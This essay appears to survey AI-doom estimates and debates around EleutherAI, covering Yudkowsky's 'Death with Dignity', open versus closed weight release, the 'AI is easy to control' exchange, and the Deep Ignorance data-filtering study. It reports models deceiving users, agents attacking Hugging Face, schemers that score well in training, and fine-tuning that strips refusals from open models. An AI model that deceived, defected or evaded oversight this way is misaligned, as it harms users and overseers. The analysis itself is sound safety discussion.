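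Gabriel Alfour went further in *Dialogue*, his written debate with Dalrymple from January 2026. He argued that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question, and that anyone who talks to them long enough starts to absorb their way of thinking. He had expected Dalrymple to regain his confidence this way. Dalrymple agreed that models still often try to deceive their users, but compared them to a student who understands calculus and still makes mistakes in the exam.

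Labenz worried that in a couple of years a model might do three months' work from a single instruction, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of actively working against its user along the way. Dalrymple's answer was to use groups. If 20 AI systems work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. If their failures are independent, 11 of the 20 would defect on the same day less than once in 10²⁷ days. But copies of one model share their training and may share their faults. Dalrymple thought that giving them different standing instructions would probably be enough, and that using different models would help too. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that different instructions would be enough, because once agents can talk to one another, their failures are no longer independent.

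His 5 per cent also leaves out something that others would include. He divides it about equally among five disasters:

- he is wrong that AI tends towards wisdom;
- solar farms crowd out the land that people need for food;
- someone uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon;
- a country launches a military strike with an AI weapon it wrongly trusts;
- two powerful coalitions of AI systems go to war.

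One percentage point is very little for the first, given how much of his evidence is private. Dalrymple also considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose all their power, which he thinks need not be bad. The AI Impacts question counted permanent and severe disempowerment as a disaster, so the future he expects might itself count as doom. This does not explain why his estimate fell, because since childhood he has expected humans to lose power, but his 5 per cent and Huebner's 90 may be estimates of different things.

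### "Death with Dignity"

Huebner's best-known statement about doom contains no estimate. On 1 April 2022, fifteen months before the interview, Yudkowsky published the post known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should work to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Despite the date, he meant something quite exact by dignity. He measured it in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one "bit". If the chance of survival is one in a thousand, one bit raises it to about two in a thousand. A gain that small is hard to get excited about, but counting bits gives people a goal they can reach. At the 10 per cent chance of survival that Huebner later gave, one bit would raise the figure to about 18 per cent, and the value of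 that gain would be clear without a special unit.

Yudkowsky still urged people to keep fighting, and wrote that those who fought longer would die with more dignity. He mainly wanted to protect their judgement. Someone who meets an unpleasant fact may think, "If that's true we're doomed anyway, so I'll assume it isn't", and then do the same with the next one. A plan that rests on three such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of fitting the real world. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survived, it would be because people had faced the real situation and were ready when some part of it turned out better than expected.

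Huebner, writing as AI_WAIFU, began his reply with an expletive. He wrote that, whatever the odds or the best course of action, adopting the goal of dying with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". He did not think he would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted, which he described as a "catgirl volcano lair". If humanity did survive, he did not want to look back and see that he had made dying well his aim. He also expected the post to push other readers into "ineffective doomerism". He said he would think carefully, make a plan, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work.

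One reader answered with the story of a man who decides early in life to build a time machine. The prize is so large that he can't bring himself to give up as the evidence turns against him, so he keeps making plans that only work if time travel is possible. If he had let himself become pessimistic, he might have invented a flying car instead. Another reader found that no longer pretending things would work out was a relief and left more room for creativity.

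A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both the post and the reply. He thought Huebner was disputing which attitude keeps people thinking clearly and working hard, not the odds. As he saw it, Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality, while Huebner was guarding against losing motivation. He advised people to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. His reading of the dispute seems right, since Huebner refused to give up in 2022 and yet put the chance of doom at 90 per cent in the 2023 interview.

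The time-machine story is a fair warning about hope in general, but it does not describe Huebner's later work well. His rule that EleutherAI's projects must not increase existential risk is a sensible guard against desperate schemes. He also did not need to believe a project would save the world to think it worth doing. In the May 2023 post, he recommended building and testing proposed alignment schemes even when researchers already knew they would fail for sufficiently powerful systems, because some problems show up only in practice.

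## How the estimate compared with views in open-source AI

Huebner put the chance of doom at 90 per cent while working for a group best known for giving language models away. His estimate and the group's work conflict less than they seem to, because whether to release a model depends on how much publishing it would change the outcome, and in which direction. Someone who expects disaster can favour publishing a small model because safety researchers need something to study. It is also consistent to think an AI takeover very unlikely and oppose publishing a model that would help people make a virus.

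In the interview, Trazzi and Huebner separated "mundane" from "apocalyptic" considerations in choosing between open and closed release. Mundane considerations arise with most new software. Openness brings cheap access, competition and outside scrutiny, but it also helps spammers and fraudsters. Apocalyptic considerations concern whether a release makes extinction or a permanent loss of control more likely. The two can conflict, since a model that helps students and small companies may also bring AGI forward by a few weeks.

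Trazzi's notes record the distinction but not Huebner's verdict on it. The closest statement on record is EleutherAI's rule, from Huebner's May 2023 post, against projects that increase existential risk on balance. The rule therefore permits a release that brings AGI slightly nearer if the research it makes possible reduces the risk by more. Huebner gave no method for weighing the two, and it is hard to imagine one. If a release lowered the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point and the research raised it by two tenths, nobody could measure either change. In practice, the rule can therefore only stop projects that are obviously reckless.

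### Why EleutherAI released its models

Connor Leahy explained EleutherAI's original reasoning in a podcast interview with the Open Source Initiative, about two years after the group began. He called it an arbitrage opportunity, because training a large model is very expensive but experimenting on a finished one is cheap. A group that paid to train a model once could therefore make such experiments possible for academics and safety researchers with little money. Stella Biderman, who later reorganised EleutherAI as a non-profit, made a similar case in a statement to the US Senate, saying that the failure to release models like GPT-3 had stifled research on their capabilities, limitations and biases.

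EleutherAI's second retrospective gives mixed evidence on whether researchers used what the group offered them. It offered partly trained versions of its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, to anyone who asked, and received "zero serious requests". Pythia, a later suite of models built for studying how networks change during training, drew much more interest. Within a week of its release, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to the group. Leahy has also pointed to interpretability research that used GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model. In a discussion titled *How harmful are improvements in AI*, one member of the group said the best case was that research on the models would lead to alignment techniques that still work on superhuman AGI. That has not happened, but the more modest claim that outsiders learned things they could not have learned through a company's interface is well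 supported.

EleutherAI also argued that secrecy gains little time. Leahy thought OpenAI had done 99 per cent of GPT-3's damage as soon as it published the paper, which showed that such a model was possible. If a few hackers could rebuild it, he said, so could the Russian government. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* lists half a dozen comparable models that well-funded organisations had already built. It then argues that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors are likely to cause more than 99 per cent of the damage, and that since they could get the technology anyway, withholding it would mostly hinder everyone else.

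The weak point is the assumption that the most dangerous actors can pay for their own models. This is reasonable for states producing propaganda, which was the kind of misuse people worried about then, but much less so for someone with a laptop who wants to make a biological weapon.

*Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a 90 per cent interval of one to six months. Meta, which had more experienced staff, would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner, with an interval of one to six weeks. These are one analyst's judgements, but they support Leahy's view that secrecy barely slows a large company. They also suggest that it slows a small group about four times as much. The estimates are for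 publishing code, and a group that has the code still has to pay for the training run, while anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of the run for free.

Leahy did not think everything should be public. He said EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. He also said the group had kept quiet about at least two discoveries that made models more capable, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he didn't believe it was.

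Leahy held these views while expecting human-level AI very soon and expecting to die because of it, so Huebner was not the only person at EleutherAI to combine severe pessimism with support for some releases. At Conjecture, Leahy later kept results secret by default until the company had judged them safe to publish, a policy he compared to wearing a seat belt.

### Weights that nobody can recall

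The main objection to open release is that it is permanent. In announcing a study discussed below, the University of Oxford noted that many governments worry about openly available models because developers cannot recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user, correct a fault or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights are on thousands of private computers. This is a reason to wait whenever the risks are unclear, since a developer can still release the weights later.

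This objection was fairly weak for EleutherAI's early releases, which were smaller and less capable than models that companies already had, but it is strong for publishing the most capable model in the world. Leahy made a similar distinction when he compared the language models of the day to electricity, which people were right not to ban, and said that future systems might be more like nuclear weapons.

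Closed release also has an important limit for someone with Huebner's worries. Keeping the weights private protects against misuse by outsiders, but it does little about a misaligned model acting from inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on OpenAI's own systems.

### "AI is easy to control"

In late 2023, a few months after the interview, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay under that title on their website, AI Optimists. Belrose then worked on interpretability at EleutherAI, including methods for detecting "deceptive-like" behaviour in language models. She and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, which they called "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk".

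A 90 per cent estimate means odds of nine to one in favour of doom, and a 1 per cent estimate means odds of 99 to one against. The two people who gave these estimates worked on neural network safety in the same organisation, but their odds differ by a factor of about 900.

Belrose and Pope's main argument is that controlling an AI system should be easier than raising a child. Parents cannot see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. "It's striking how well these black box alignment methods work," they write. They call an AI system a "white box" because its developers can read and change any parameter, choose everything the system sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly.

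They also thought human values would be easy to learn, since values that nearly everyone in a society shares and children pick up within a few years cannot be very complicated. They expected an AI system to learn these values before it became dangerous, and then to want to stay moral as it grew more powerful. In their view, each generation of controllable AI could also help control the next.

Belrose and Pope also argued that training would work against an AI that only pretends to be good. Training uses gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts every parameter in whatever direction improves the system's score. If an AI is secretly planning to kill you, they wrote, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely". Their reasoning was that a plot takes up circuitry that could be improving the score instead, so training would dismantle it. Pope has argued elsewhere that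 networks favour the shortest circuit that solves a problem. On that view, a system that wants to do the task has an advantage, because it needs fewer steps than one that wants something else and has to work out each time that it should do the task for now.

This is a serious argument, but it relies on plotting lowering the system's score during training. A schemer that performs every task well, because it understands that it must, gets the same score as an honest system, and gradient descent responds only to the score. Pope's point about short circuits gives a reason to expect honest systems more often, but not 99 times in 100.

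Steve Byrnes, the first speaker in EleutherAI's alignment series, soon wrote a detailed reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). He first assumed for the sake of argument that there was an easy technical way to control AI, but was still pessimistic because some people would not use it. People who badly want to win a war, make a fortune or become famous may build AIs with the same drive. Others will build uncontrolled AIs because they think AIs deserve aims of their own, or just to see what happens. The world would then contain both supervised systems and ruthless uncontrolled ones, and survival would depend partly on whether attack or defence was easier. Byrnes thought reasonable people could disagree about that, but he did not think careful thought could lead to a figure as low as 1 per cent.

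Belrose answered that the 1 per cent left out misuse. She added that good people have more or less kept dangerous people under control for millennia, so good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue ones. A reader replied by citing the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans. The reader's argument is stronger. Humanity has tended to survive its worst members, but there is much less reason to expect a group to be safe when another becomes far more powerful, and the fear about AI is that humans will be the weaker group.

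Byrnes also disputed how much white-box access helps. He argued that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why quite quickly, but that it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a language model reliably writes "apple" instead of "banana", even with every number in the model available. Soares made the same point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, writing that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. He agreed that researchers could probably close the gap eventually, but worried that dangerous systems would arrive first.

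The last disagreement was about what kind of AI is coming. Byrnes expected it to work more like a brain, which keeps learning as it thinks. He thought an experiment on such a system would go out of date as soon as the system learned something new. If future AI were trained like the language models of 2023, he found many of the essay's optimistic claims "pretty plausible", along with many pessimistic ones. Belrose denied that her case depended on language models. She said developers could let a system keep learning during the experiment and could still edit its parameters directly.

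Byrnes showed in his reply that an estimate of 1 per cent requires at least as much confidence as Huebner's 90 per cent, because nearly every route to a takeover would have to fail. He did not argue that the risk is anywhere near 90 per cent. Part of the gap between the estimates also comes from definitions, since Belrose and Pope excluded misuse and Huebner's definition is not on record. But counting misuse would have to raise their estimate enormously to bring it close to his.

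### Was the open-source community more optimistic?

Christoph Schuhmann is the best example of an optimist about openness among the podcast's guests. He co-founded LAION, the non-profit that released LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Alan Chan, a doctoral student who helped Trazzi with some interviews, questioned him for an episode released in May 2023. According to the chapter titles Trazzi published, Schuhmann said that "Most People Use Technology To Do Good Things", that regulating generative models "Won't Lead Anywhere", and that developers should deploy carefully instead of slowing down. He also thought society should "Face The Tsunami", so he expected large changes. The episode ended with existential risk, but his view is not clear from that chapter's title.

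Schuhmann's remark about most people does not fit well with EleutherAI's case for release. If 1 per cent of dangerous actors cause nearly all the damage, the good intentions of the majority are not very reassuring. EleutherAI favoured release for the much gloomier reason that it thought the worst actors could not be stopped.

Pope supported openness for a different reason. Because he thinks AI will be easy to control, he worries about who will control it. A government could use obedient AI to read every message its citizens send, and rich organisations could buy intelligence that is loyal to them. Running a trained model costs far less than training it, so wide access could spread that power. He considers rules that permanently restrict who may use the best models to be among the most dangerous rules. In his view, openness protects people from one another, but Huebner's 90 per cent estimate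 concerns a danger that wide access does not obviously reduce.

Support for openness therefore did not reliably indicate a low estimate of doom. EleutherAI's head of alignment put the chance of doom at 90 per cent, and one of its founders expected to die, while Belrose, in the same organisation, put the chance at 1 per cent. EleutherAI's stated aims in May 2023 included minimising existential risk from AI. Leahy said that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four of them to work on alignment. He also said that other open-source groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, thought everything should be public, and he strongly disagreed with them.

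The views of a few prominent people don't show what a whole community thought, and those who came to fear open release had a reason to leave the community, as Leahy partly did. Still, taking the risk seriously was normal at EleutherAI, so if Huebner was unusual there, it was because his estimate was so high.

### Filtering, and open weights in 2026

In 2025 EleutherAI returned to the release question with an experiment. Most safeguards teach a model to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and with open weights a user can train the refusals away. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Deep Ignorance* that existing safeguards rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such training. They asked whether a model could be made safer by never learning the dangerous material.

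The team filtered text about dual-use subjects, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, out of the training data, concentrating on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, they produced 18 models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on unfiltered data as a baseline, and the other 17 had filtered data or other safeguards. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

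This is a large improvement on a few dozen steps, and it partly answers the objection about recall, since knowledge that a model never had does not need recalling. But when the team gave a filtered model the dangerous information, as a search tool might, the model could still use it. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Researchers at EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have wanted to study how filtering scales, which would help settle this.

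Filtering training data is also a defence against misuse, and would do little about misalignment. A developer can remove papers on virology and keep a useful model. But to take control, a system would need the ability to plan, persuade and write code, and nobody knows how to remove those abilities and still have a product worth releasing.

The idea of filtering training data has reached politicians. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* quotes the British MP Sarah Edwards, who asked at a hearing in October 2026 why models need to train on "everything in the world". In the same online discussion, one participant feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another had seen little evidence that open-source developers were using it at all.

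That matters more than it would have in 2023, because EleutherAI no longer supplies the leading open models. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out in February 2022, but by the end of that year it was tied for sixth. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the strongest closed ones. Huebner's rule about existential risk does not bind the companies that make them. If a closed laboratory built AGI in 2028 and the gap stayed the same, the world would have some months to prepare before anyone could download something similar.
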